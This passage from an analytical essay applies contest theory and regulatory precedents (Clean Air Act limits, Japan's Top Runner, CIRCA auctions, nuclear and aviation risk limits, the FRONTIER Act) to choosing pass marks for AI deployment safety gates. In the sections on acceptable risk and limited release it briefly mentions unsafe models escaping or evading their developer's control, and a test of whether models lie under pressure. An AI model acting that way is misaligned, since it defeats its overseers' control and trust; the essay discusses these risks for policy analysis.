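Proposition 4 compares these schemes with more elaborate ones that use the exact scores, for example by paying more for a wider margin of victory. The alternatives have to treat players alike, never pay a player less for a higher score, and stay within the same budget. If the logarithm of the noise density is concave, as it is for the normal distribution, none of them draws more effort than winner-take-all with the best standard. If the logarithm is convex, none draws more effort than equal sharing with the best standard. It follows that requiring the winner to beat the runner-up by a set margin draws less effort than the best fixed standard.

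### The route through likelihood ratios

In *Microfounded Contest Design*, Kirkegaard (2020) derives a minimum standard by working out which scores to reward. In his model, the organiser can choose a winner for every possible combination of scores. As with a lone developer, a score should earn the prize only if its likelihood ratio is positive, meaning that more effort makes that score more likely. The best rule multiplies each player's likelihood ratio by a weight specific to that player and gives the prize to the player with the highest result, but withholds it if nobody's ratio is positive.

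When effort shifts a single-peaked distribution without changing its shape, this approach and the one using max{X, t} both put the pass mark at the peak. They also give the same figure for the effort of a single player. In a Tullock contest with one player, the formula for e* gives 1/e, or about 0.37 of the prize, and Kirkegaard derives the same figure as the most effort any rule can draw from one agent in the corresponding model. That is 47 percent more than a quarter of the prize, the limit for each agent in an ordinary contest with no favourites.

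Kirkegaard allows players to differ in cost and ability and does not require additive noise, but he assumes that the likelihood ratio always rises with the score. That assumption fails in the three-peaked example, where the ratio is positive from 0.5 to 0.75, negative from 0.75 to 1, and positive again above 1. Rewarding only positive ratios would reward noise of 0.6 and 1.1 but not 0.9, so a player at 0.9 could gain by doing worse. The proof by Drugov and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't use the likelihood ratio, but it assumes identical players and additive noise.

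Kirkegaard (2023) later finds in *Contest Design with Stochastic Performance* that the best design still includes eligibility standards when the number of prizes can depend on the scores. The standard therefore does not seem to depend on the players being identical.

### If the number of licences were limited

A deployment gate has no quota, but a regulator that capped the number of licences would face a problem closer to university admissions or research grants. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) studies contests in which the organiser must award prizes to a fixed share of entrants, and there are so many entrants that no single one affects the outcome. When the noise is large, the organiser gets the most total effort by giving a prize to everyone above a threshold, but when the noise is small, it does better to hold a lottery among those who reach the threshold.

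The lottery weakens the reward for reaching the threshold just enough to keep everyone in. Without it, low noise lets the organiser tell good entrants from bad ones, but also makes each extra point of effort very valuable near the threshold. Entrants then try to outdo one another, and the threshold rises until some of them prefer to stay out. Because each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, the extra work of those who remain doesn't make up for the work lost.

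The running example shows the same pattern if the regulator can license exactly half of the developers. With a standard deviation of 10, developers do the same 10 points of work under a sure award as under an ordinary gate. With a standard deviation of 5, about a quarter of the developers drop out and the others do 18 points each, for an average of just under 14. If the regulator instead sets a mark of about 74, which six in ten developers reach, and licenses about 82 percent of those, every developer does almost 16 points.

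An ordinary gate doesn't need the lottery, because the regulator can lower the mark and let more developers pass. Turning away some models that met the standard would also be hard to justify to their developers.

### Permission and market leadership

Permission to deploy resembles equal sharing, except that the regulator has no fixed sum to divide. In the tournament, two developers sharing 100 could win at most 50 each, so each would do only 5 points of work. This is why winner-take-all beats equal sharing when the noise is normal. A regulator can grant a permission worth the full 100 to every developer that passes. Each developer then does 10 points of work, as it would without rivals, and the best pass mark is at the global mode however many developers there are.

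Only one developer can lead the market, but the competition to lead it matches a winner-take-all contest only if the safest model wins. Customers may well choose on price and capability instead, in which case the safety test determines only which models can compete. For a developer deciding how much safety work to do, market leadership then resembles a random draw among all the models that passed, so a pass is worth less as more rivals pass.

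Drugov and colleagues cover this case in the 2022 version. If prizes shrink as more players pass, the best standard is above the mode rather than at it, provided that the density is smooth there. A stricter mark now also reduces the number of players who pass, which makes each pass more valuable. Applying their formulas to the running example shows how far the mark moves.

| What a developer can win | Developers | Best mark compared with the expected score | Effort, in points | Chance of passing |
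|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for every pass | any number | equal | 10.0 | 50% |
| 100 for the highest safety score | 2 | equal | 8.5 | 50% |
| 100 for the highest safety score | 6 | equal | 5.3 | 50% |
| 100 for one model drawn from those that pass | 2 | 2.4 points above | 7.7 | 40% |
| 100 for one model drawn from those that pass | 6 | 7.1 points above | 4.4 | 24% |

With two developers, the shift is small. With six, a pass mark at the typical score would draw only 3.3 points of effort instead of 4.4, and the best pass mark fails three models out of four. The argument for a typical score is therefore strongest when passing is valuable in itself, for instance because every developer that passes can sell to some customers. It is weaker when most of the value of passing comes from rivals being kept out of the market.

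## The case for aiming at the best achievable score

A supporter of a frontier mark can accept the theorem about effort but reject effort as the goal. A developer confident of clearing a mark set at the typical score gains nothing by making its model even safer. And if one developer discovers and publishes a better safety method, such as a way to train models to be much harder to misuse, the others can adopt it with far less work than it took to discover. On this view, the best method anyone finds matters more than how hard everyone works, and developers will look for an outstanding method only if an ordinary one isn't enough to pass.

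A developer stops at the mark without noise, but noise gives it a reason to aim higher. In the running example, a developer facing a mark of 56 aims for 66, since the extra 10 points protect it against bad luck. With a mark of 70, it aims for 70, and its model does better than 70 half the time.

### The best of six

The argument about the best method is harder to answer. Among six identical developers, the best model beats the expected score by about 13 points on average, so it would score about 83 with a pass mark of 70. If the mark were 90, the developers would do almost no safety work, and the best model would average about 73.

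A hard mark might still push developers to gamble on unusual methods. The theorem leaves this out because it holds the spread of results fixed. Suppose each developer could switch to an untested method that doubles the standard deviation to 20 without changing the average. At a mark of 56, a developer would refuse, because it will probably pass anyway and a wider spread would mostly hurt its chances. At a mark of 90, it would accept, because its chance of passing would rise from about 0.1 percent to 8 percent. But it would also accept at a mark of 70. The best of six would then average about 90 under the mark of 70 and 87 under the mark of 90, because developers would still work more under the lower mark.

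*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models a contest closer to a hunt for a breakthrough. Each player pays for one attempt at a time and sees the result before deciding whether to try again. The best result wins a fixed prize. If there is no limit on attempts, each player stops at its first result in the top fraction Nc/W of all possible results, where N is the number of players, c the cost of an attempt and W the prize. With a prize of 100 and attempts costing 5 each, two developers would each keep trying until they got a result in the top 10 percent, while six would each stop at a result in the top 30 percent. Developers can therefore have good reason to seek excellent results without any pass mark, provided that the best result wins a prize.

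Ozdenoren and Erkurt also recount a finding by the economist Curtis Taylor, who in 1995 advised sponsors of research contests to "aim short". A sponsor does best by setting the quality threshold below the ideal, because firms may fail to reach the ideal. Taylor's threshold is the quality at which firms stop searching, so it bears on pass marks only by analogy. But as in the frontier argument, his sponsor wants a single excellent result, and still gains by asking for less than the ideal.

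### Limits based on the cleanest factories

Environmental law has long based rules on top performers. Under section 7412 of the U.S. Code, part of the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits hazardous air pollutants from each category of factory or other source. The limit for existing sources must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent, or by the best five in categories with fewer than 30 sources. New sources must at least match the best-controlled similar source already operating. The EPA can set a stricter limit if it finds one achievable, taking cost into account, and it must review its limits at least every eight years.

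A regulator could apply these formulas to AI, using the scores that models reached before there was a pass mark. The table shows where the mark would fall in the running example and how much effort a developer would put in.

| Basis for the mark | Pass mark | Effort if the noise has a standard deviation of 10 | Effort if there is no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best five of six models | 62.5 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
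| Best of six models | 72.7 | 9.5 | 12.7 |
| Average of the best 12 percent of 1,000 models | 76.7 | 5.1 | 16.7 |
| Best of 1,000 models | 92.4 | almost 0 | 0 |

The best score among six models is not extreme. A pass mark set there is less than 3 points above the ideal mark of 70 and elicits about 95 percent of the possible effort. With only six or so developers, setting the mark at the current leader's score can be nearly the same as setting it at the typical score after everyone has responded. The two policies differ substantially when the leader is the best of a very large number of developers, or when the regulator asks for a score that nobody has reached.

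The last column suggests why rules based on top performers can suit factories. A factory owner can often buy the equipment its cleanest competitor uses and expect similar emissions, so there is little noise. A strict limit then leads to more work on cutting emissions, until compliance costs more than it is worth. The same would apply to AI if a published safety method worked about equally well for everyone who adopted it. If developers using the same method got very different results, the column with noise would be the better guide.

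Congress recognized that the best current performance might not be safe enough. Within eight years of setting a limit, the EPA has to issue a stricter one if the public still lacks "an ample margin of safety". For pollutants that may cause cancer, it must act if the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is still one in a million or more.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan's energy-efficiency targets for appliances and vehicles can be higher than the best product on sale achieves. According to the government's guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), officials find the most efficient product on the market in each category and add the improvement they expect from new technology. Manufacturers get between three and ten years to reach the target.

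The programme is less strict than this suggests. Officials ignore products that rely on a rare technology with an uncertain future, and products that a company probably sells at a loss to improve its image. They adjust targets for size, so a 21-inch television doesn't have to use as little power as a 15-inch one. A manufacturer complies if the average of everything it ships in a category meets the target, so it can offset inefficient models with efficient ones. If its average falls far short of the target, the minister can advise it to improve, then publish the advice, and finally order it to comply. The International Energy Agency's *Top Runner Programme* (2024) notes that Japan still allows the sale of products that miss the standard.

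Efficiency has improved a great deal under it. *Briefing sheet*, from the Energy Conservation Center, Japan, reports that petrol cars improved by 48.8 percent between 1995 and 2010, against a government forecast of 22.8 percent. Refrigerators improved by 43.0 percent between 2005 and 2010, against a forecast of 21.0 percent. Of the 26 results in the center's guide, 22 beat the forecast and three fell short, the worst with an improvement of 13.1 percent against a forecast of 30.3 percent.

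The standards that Top Runner replaced required much less. *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program* describes them as the product of negotiations with industry and says officials seldom revised them. *Household Appliances*, an evaluation for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, reports that refrigerators improved by only 15 percent between 1979 and 1997, and air conditioners by about 6 percent up to 1990. Manufacturers could usually comply with technology they already had. This fits the part of the theorem that favours raising a lax mark, but it is weak evidence for raising the mark to the best achievable level, especially since prices, technology and labelling changed over the same years.

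APEC puts the electricity saved by 2010 at 110 to 150 terawatt-hours, up to a quarter of Japan's conservation target, but could not tell whether the savings were worth the cost. Kainou (2007), in *Why Do Top Runner Energy Efficiency Standard Regulations...*, found that for cars, refrigerators and air conditioners, consumers saved more on energy than manufacturers spent on meeting the targets, but for personal computers and microwave ovens, the net cost was around ¥100,000 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. Kainou attributes the high costs to targets that were too hard or that ran into unexpected technical problems, and adds that officials can hardly judge how hard a target is before anyone has done the research.

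His explanation for the successes is the best argument in the Japanese evidence for a demanding mark. Carmakers knew that better fuel economy would save drivers money, but they feared that a rival would spend its budget on roomier interiors or better handling and win their customers. A standard that applied to everyone removed much of that risk. AI developers may hesitate over safety work for the same reason. But a common mark at the typical score would also reassure them, so the argument supports having a binding standard more than setting it at the best achievable score.

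Evidence on research spending is thinner. bigEE, an information service on energy efficiency, reports that Top Runner and the related labels raised appliance makers' research and development (R&D) spending by 9.5 percent. Managi, Hibiki and Arimura found that exhaust rules raised R&D spending at 75 firms in the Japanese car industry between 1990 and 2002, most of all among the companies that assemble cars. Neither result shows how much R&D spending would have changed under a stricter or looser standard.

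APEC also concluded that Top Runner encourages incremental rather than innovative change. This counts against the argument about the best method, because it suggests that firms told to match the best existing product mostly refine what they already have. Better scores may also fail to achieve the wider aim. Inoue and Matsumoto (2019), in *An examination of losses in energy savings after the Japanese Top Runner Program*, note that household electricity use rose even as appliances became more efficient.

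Top Runner's targets look like best-score targets when officials announce them, but most manufacturers can meet them by the deadline. This is compatible with the theorem, under which the optimal pass mark is a score that is typical after firms have responded. A deployment gate that gave developers several years' notice could work the same way if the regulator could predict that far ahead. AILuminate's Excellent grade has no such deadline.

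### Prizes for feats nobody had achieved

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless car to complete a 142-mile desert course. The best car, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.32 miles, and nobody won the prize. Drugov and colleagues use the race to show that a contest can end with nobody reaching the standard. They add that DARPA wanted to boost innovation in autonomous vehicles generally, so an unclaimed prize was not necessarily a failure.

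DARPA held a second race in October 2005, on a 132-mile course with a $2 million prize. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 finalists went farther than any vehicle had in 2004.

If teams had cared only about the prize money and judged their chances by the first race, many should have given up. Doubling the prize helped, and teams could also gain publicity, research funding and experience without finishing. Failure did them little harm, and they could try again. They may also have been much closer to the standard than they looked, because miles covered are a poor measure of how much work remains. A car that gets stuck at mile 7 may need only a few repairs to go another hundred miles.

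A deployment gate could offer some of the same rewards if the regulator published the scores of models that failed, but fewer if it kept them secret. A developer that can't release its model loses revenue that a university team never had. Famous prizes are also a biased sample. The Google Lunar X Prize offered $20 million to the first private team to land a rover on the Moon, but expired in 2018 without a winner.

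The Netflix Prize combined a hard standard with smaller rewards for progress. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for an algorithm that predicted customers' film ratings at least 10 percent more accurately than its own, and $50,000 each year for the best progress so far. The leading team reached 8.43 percent in the first year and 9.44 percent in the second, and the winning team reached 10.06 percent in 2009. A demanding standard was safer to use here because teams could submit repeatedly and see how far they had to go, so they faced much less noise than a developer with a single attempt.

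Netflix also required winners to publish their methods, as someone who wants good methods to spread would advise. But it never used the complete winning system, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. It did use two algorithms from the entry that won the first progress prize, which was smaller than the main prize. So the most useful discovery came from a team that had not yet reached the 10 percent standard.

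### An attainable mark with a premium above it

A regulator could keep the pass mark within reach and reward developers separately for beating it. XPRIZE Carbon Removal, a $100 million contest, works in roughly this way. Drugov and colleagues describe a contest that requires entrants to remove at least 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide per year and offers a top prize of $50 million and three further prizes of $10 million each.

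Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a scheme of this kind for AI models. They call it CIRCA, for Compliance-Incentivized Regulatory-Centered Auction, and it has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a safety threshold, which costs every developer the same amount to reach.
2. Each developer works out what deployment is worth to it, and what it would gain from a premium such as a tax credit or faster approval. It knows its own valuations but only the general distribution of everyone else's.
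3. Developers that expect to gain spend money on safety and submit their models. They can't recover the money if they fail, which makes this an all-pay auction, in which losing bidders pay too.
4. The regulator rejects every model below the threshold and approves the rest.
5. It pairs the approved models at random and gives the premium to the developer of the safer model in each pair.

Without the premium, a developer either spends exactly what the threshold costs or stays out, which is the frontier supporter's complaint in mathematical form. With the premium, Bornstein and colleagues derive an equilibrium in which every participant spends more than that:

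spending = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

Here p is the cost of reaching the threshold, v is what the premium is worth to the developer, and F(v) is the share of developers that value it less. The last two terms together equal the developer's chance of winning multiplied by the premium's average value to the rivals it beats.

In the running example without noise, a mark of 70 costs 20 to reach. If developers' valuations of the premium are spread evenly between 0 and 20, a developer with the middle valuation spends an extra 2.5 and scores about 70.6. The one with the highest valuation spends an extra 10 and scores about 72. All of them exceed the mark, but by at most about 2 points, because each further point costs more than the last.

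Bornstein and colleagues report that, compared with a threshold alone, CIRCA raises spending on safety by more than 20 percent and participation by more than 15 percent. They calculated both figures from their own formulas, using two assumed distributions of how much developers value deployment. The first figure measures spending, although they call it a gain in compliance. In the running example, 20 percent more spending would raise a score of 70 by only about 1 point.

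The comparison also favours CIRCA because only CIRCA offers a premium. Some of the additional developers take part just because there is more to win. In the running example, a developer that values the premium at 10 expects to gain 2.5 from competing for it, after its extra spending. If the regulator instead gave the premium to half of the approved developers by lottery, the same developer would expect to gain 5. So a lottery would attract reluctant developers more strongly, but it would give them no reason to exceed the mark.

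CIRCA's larger weakness is its assumption that a given amount of spending always buys the same level of safety. Bornstein and colleagues tested the link between spending and safety by training image classifiers on data with different racial mixes. As the minority share rose from 5 to 50 percent, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.55 to 9.38. But each figure is an average over ten training runs, which hides the variation between runs that determines whether a single submitted model passes. The experiment supports the claim that more spending helps on average, which is weaker than the assumption behind the equilibrium.

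When there is noise, the theorem still applies with a premium, because a reward for passing plus a bonus for the leader is another way of dividing the prizes. The best mark is still at the peak, provided there is only one peak. In a two-developer version of the running example, a pass is worth 100 to each developer, and the higher scorer gets a premium of 20 if it passes. The premium raises effort from 10 points to 11.7 at the best mark, and from 1.3 to 2.8 if the mark is 20 points too low. If the mark is 20 points too high, effort rises only to 1.6, because a developer must still pass to win the premium.

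A premium for the safest model therefore addresses much of the concern of those who want the pass mark set at the best achievable score, without making the evaluation nearly impossible to pass. The regulator could also require the winner to publish its method, as Netflix did for its prize. If the noise in scores is normally distributed, a single top prize draws at least as much effort from a given budget as any more elaborate scale of payments.

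### If each pass has a cost

Drugov and colleagues remark that the best standard rises if the organiser minds paying prizes. For a safety regulator, the possible harm from each model it approves plays the same role as the prize payment. In the running example, suppose the regulator would give up k points of safety work to turn a guaranteed pass into a guaranteed failure. The best pass mark is then 0.4k points above the developer's expected score.

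| Points the regulator would give up to prevent a pass (k) | Best pass mark | Effort, in points | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 73 | 9 | 34% |
| 25 | 76 | 6 | 16% |
| 50 | 81 | 1.3 | 2% |

A regulator that is worried enough about releases can therefore justify a mark that hardly any model reaches, but such a mark prompts very little safety work. The right value of k depends on how much harm an approved model might do, which can't be inferred from the best score any developer has achieved.

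## The case for a pass mark set by acceptable risk

Supporters of a pass mark set by acceptable risk think a deployment gate exists to keep dangerous models out, and that any extra effort it draws from developers is a side benefit. If most developers fall short, their models stay off the market until the models improve.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Safety engineers usually measure risk by combining the severity of a harm with its likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples of the limits that result. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Neither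 limit depends on how safe the typical aircraft or reactor is. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents rather than letting manufacturers choose their own.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar approach for AI. Developers and governments would estimate how likely and how bad each severe outcome would be, then decide which combinations of likelihood and harm are intolerable. They would leave a margin for errors in the estimates and consult a range of interested groups before setting the limits.

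### From a risk limit to a score

To turn a limit into a pass mark, the regulator needs an estimate of how often bad answers lead to harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get a model's help with a biological weapon. Each time the model helps, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a deadly attack that would not otherwise have happened. If the regulator applies the nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the model can help with at most 100 of the attempts. It must refuse at least 90 percent, so the pass mark is 90.

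| Attempts per year | Chance that the model's help leads to an attack | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | none needed |

An estimate of the chance in the middle column could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to move the pass mark from 90 to 99 or make a pass mark unnecessary. Ziosi and colleagues note that some risks, such as losing control of a model, have no relevant historical data.

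This is a serious weakness, but choosing a typical score doesn't avoid it. A regulator that sets the mark at 70 because developers usually score 70 accepts whatever risk goes with that score without having estimated it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* makes the related point that tests of dangerous capability can build in an unstated tolerance for risk.

Most frontier developers rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often leave out circumstances such as the number and skill of attackers. In the table, doubling the number of attempts halves the share of them that the model can safely help with, even though the model is the same.

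Some developers publish numerical pass marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. The same developer requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. On a 100-point scale where higher scores are safer, these are pass marks of 95 and 50.

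Such marks are easy to check, but readers can't tell from them how much harm the developer considers acceptable. If each attempt to get a restricted question answered had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

### What a test can rule out

Testing alone cannot confirm limits as strict as those in aviation. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure, and one in a billion would take about 3 billion. The trials would also have to resemble what real users do, including users who try to cause harm.

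Aircraft engineers face the same problem and deal with it partly by combining the known failure rates of components. A language model has no comparable list of parts. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as something the company aspires to, and says that new kinds of complexity at each level of capability make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues add that a safety case may create false confidence because it can't rule out a risk that nobody has thought of.

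Tests of dangerous capability may also miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous threshold, but a high score on them doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold simply because it couldn't rule that out.

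This caution amounts to a safety margin. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one to cover weak testing, safeguards that people may get around, and later improvements in capability. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave one out. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they are.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

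OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. It covers, among other harms, single incidents that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. If the risk left after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. But the framework describes its tiers of risk in words and does not specify an acceptable probability of an attack. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons when it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat.

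OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the limit. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put a test of acceptable risk into federal law. Developers' safeguards would have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. As in OpenAI's framework, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

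This test allows more risk from a more useful model. Suppose a model might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If its benefits are worth $10 billion, the test allows up to a 1 percent chance of disaster, but if they are worth $100 billion, it allows up to a 10 percent chance. The aviation limit, by contrast, is the same however profitable the plane is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to price.

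Several parties would share the job of turning the bill's test into actual limits:

- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would name risk thresholds in their own published frameworks.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.
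- Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and metrics.
- A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license only verifiers with adequate plans.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that verifiers would use the comparison of benefits and risks as their benchmark. Verifiers would have a reason to be strict, because they could lose their licence if models they had verified turned out to fall short, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

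Even so, a bad assessment under the bill would lead to recommended corrections and a public report, but would not in itself block a release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the bill lets developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat.

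Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. It went to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress convenes in January 2027.

The executive branch has built what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of mid-October, the administration had not released the framework behind it, so the public could not tell how much risk officials would accept.

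### An acceptable level of 80

Suppose a regulator's risk analysis shows that a model in the running example needs a true safety level of at least 80. Suppose also that the test measures safety exactly, so all the noise is real variation between models. A mark of 70 draws the most effort, while a mark of 80 keeps out every model below the required level. The table shows the results for 100 models under each mark and under a compromise of 76.

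| Pass mark | Average safety of all 100 models | Models that pass | Acceptably safe passes | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 50 | 16 | 34 |
| 76 | 66 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 80 | 62 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When the pass mark is 70, false passes make up 68 percent of all passes. A mark of 80 prevents all false passes, but only about 4 percent of models pass, and average safety falls to 62, barely above the 60 that developers would reach with no gate.

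The mark of 70 also puts about 12 more acceptably safe models into use, which brings benefits, but it releases 34 unacceptable ones as well. It therefore does more good overall only if the average unacceptable model released does less than about a third as much net harm as an acceptable model does good. That might be true of chatbots that sometimes give poor financial advice, but it is very unlikely to be true of models that could help kill thousands of people.

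Average safety matters more if developers still use the models that fail. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, with little outside scrutiny. An unsafe model could escape its developer's control or help an employee do harm without reaching the public. For these risks, the mark of 70 has an advantage because it makes the average model 8 points safer. The FRONTIER Act would address internal use directly by including it in verifiers' assessments.

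### When the differences are only luck

Now suppose that all the noise comes from measurement. Identical developers do the same amount of work, so their models are equally safe and their scores differ only by luck. With a mark of 70, every model has a true safety level of 70 and half of them pass. The models that fail are no more dangerous than the ones that pass.

If the acceptable level is 80, all of those passes are false. Raising the mark to 80 doesn't help, because developers then do so little work that every model has a true level of 62, and the 4 percent that pass do so by luck.

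The gate still gives developers a reason to work, which may be enough to justify it. If the acceptable level were 65, a mark of 70 would bring every model above that level, whereas without a gate every model would be at 60. But the regulator would then have to reject half of a set of equally safe models. Once developers have done the work, rejecting those models prevents no harm, so the regulator would be under pressure to approve them. If developers expected the regulator to give in, they would have less reason to do the work.

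Most tests probably mix luck with real variation. If each accounts for half the variance in scores, a model that scores exactly 80 under a mark of 80 has an expected true level of only 71, halfway between its score and the average of 62. About 91 percent of the models that pass under that mark are false passes, compared with 85 percent under a mark of 70. The stricter mark still reduces false passes from 42 to 3 in every 100 models tested, but only because so few models pass. A pass is weaker evidence of safety under the stricter mark, because developers have done less work and high scores depend more on luck.

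### Whether a strict limit stops safety work

An obvious objection to a mark of 80 is that developers put in only about 2 points of effort, because they have so little hope of meeting it.

But if release were worth twice as much, or safety work cost half as much, a mark of 80 would also draw the most effort. Half of the models would then pass, and none of those passes would be false if the noise were real variation. A regulator that can't accept a lower mark could therefore try to make safety work cheaper, for example by paying for research that every developer can use.

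The example also gives each developer only one chance, whereas in risk management a developer normally keeps adding safeguards and reassessing the model while the remaining risk is too high. Suppose a developer learns exactly how safe its model is before deciding how much safety work to do at the usual cost. A release worth 100 justifies up to 22.4 points of work, so the developer can raise any model that starts above about 57.6 to a mark of 80. About 59 percent of models would then pass, with no false passes. The average safety of all models would be 68, close to the 70 that the best one-chance gate achieves.

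This is probably the best answer to the objection, but it works only if the test is accurate and developers can still fix problems at a reasonable cost after training. If scores depend heavily on luck, repeated assessment also gives an unchanged model more chances to pass.

OpenAI is one real example of a developer responding to a limit based on harm. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, it said it was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and security. One reason was preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The other was a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell how much of the work the threshold prompted. The example shows that a company near such a limit may work harder instead of giving up, but contest theory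 also predicts this when the limit is within reach.

### A fixed floor with a moving target above it

A regulator can use one score to limit risk and another to encourage effort. The UK nuclear limits already allow for this. Between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels of risk, safety engineers apply a principle called ALARP, under which an operator that meets the minimum must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

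For the moving part, Ziosi and colleagues describe GAMAB, a principle from European transport regulation named from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Used alone, a moving standard can drift through what they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. If each AI developer compares its new model with its own last one or with a rival's, total risk can rise gradually without showing up in any single comparison. A fixed floor would limit how far the standard could slip.

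Suppose the acceptable level in the running example is only 60. A pass mark of 60 draws 7.5 points of effort. If the regulator adds a bonus worth 20, such as a tax credit, for every model that also reaches the new typical score of about 69, effort rises to 8.8 points and 81 percent of models reach 60. A single pass mark of 70 would raise effort to 10 points but reject half of the models, including many that are acceptably safe.

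The bonus, like a premium for the safest model, adds little effort when the floor is out of reach. With a floor of 80, it raises effort from 2.0 points to at most 2.7, wherever the regulator sets the higher target.

### A limited release below the floor

If the floor is too high to motivate developers, the regulator could offer a smaller reward for a lower score. The developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* allows for something similar, saying that a model with a high risk of malicious hacking might still be worth releasing to trusted parties if it would help defenders more than attackers. The review argues that the developer's framework should then give the thresholds for that decision.

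In the running example, suppose a limited release is worth 50 and a full release is worth another 50. The mark for full release stays at 80, and the mark for limited release is 67, the typical score once developers have responded. Developers do 7.2 points of work instead of 2, and 10 percent of models qualify for full release instead of 4 percent. If the noise is real variation, all the models that qualify for full release are acceptably safe.

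Another 40 percent of models qualify only for limited release, so the design works only if restricting access makes them safe enough. If a score is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, a model that scores 67 complies with 33 percent and one that scores 80 complies with 20 percent. Restricting access would have to prevent about two fifths of harmful requests to make up the difference. It would do little about dangers that don't depend on who uses the model, such as the model evading its developer's control.

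### More precise tests

When the noise comes from measurement, a more precise test can improve both safety and effort. Averaging nine independent runs of the test would reduce the standard deviation from 10 points to 3.3. With a pass mark of 77, every developer would then do about 20 points of work, which would bring every model to a true level of about 80, and about four in five would pass. No mark on the original test could bring the models' true level above 70.

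The runs would need independent errors as well as independent questions. If the grading software misgrades the same kind of answer every time, the average of nine runs will contain the same error. More precise measurement also doesn't reduce real variation between models. To reduce that, developers would need training methods that give more consistent results.

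## Does effort really peak when the pass mark is near the typical score?

Drugov and colleagues prove their theorem but do not test it on data. Teachers and sales staff have worked under real pass marks for decades, however, and economists have measured how they respond. The claim that effort peaks at a typical score contains three predictions:

- People concentrate on work whose result is likely to land close to the mark.
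- Effort falls on both sides, whether the mark is too easy or too hard.
- Total effort is greatest when the mark is at the peak of the results.

Researchers can test the first two with a single pass mark, by comparing people or tasks at different distances from it. The third is harder to test because someone has to move the mark while keeping the reward the same.

### Pupils near the proficiency line

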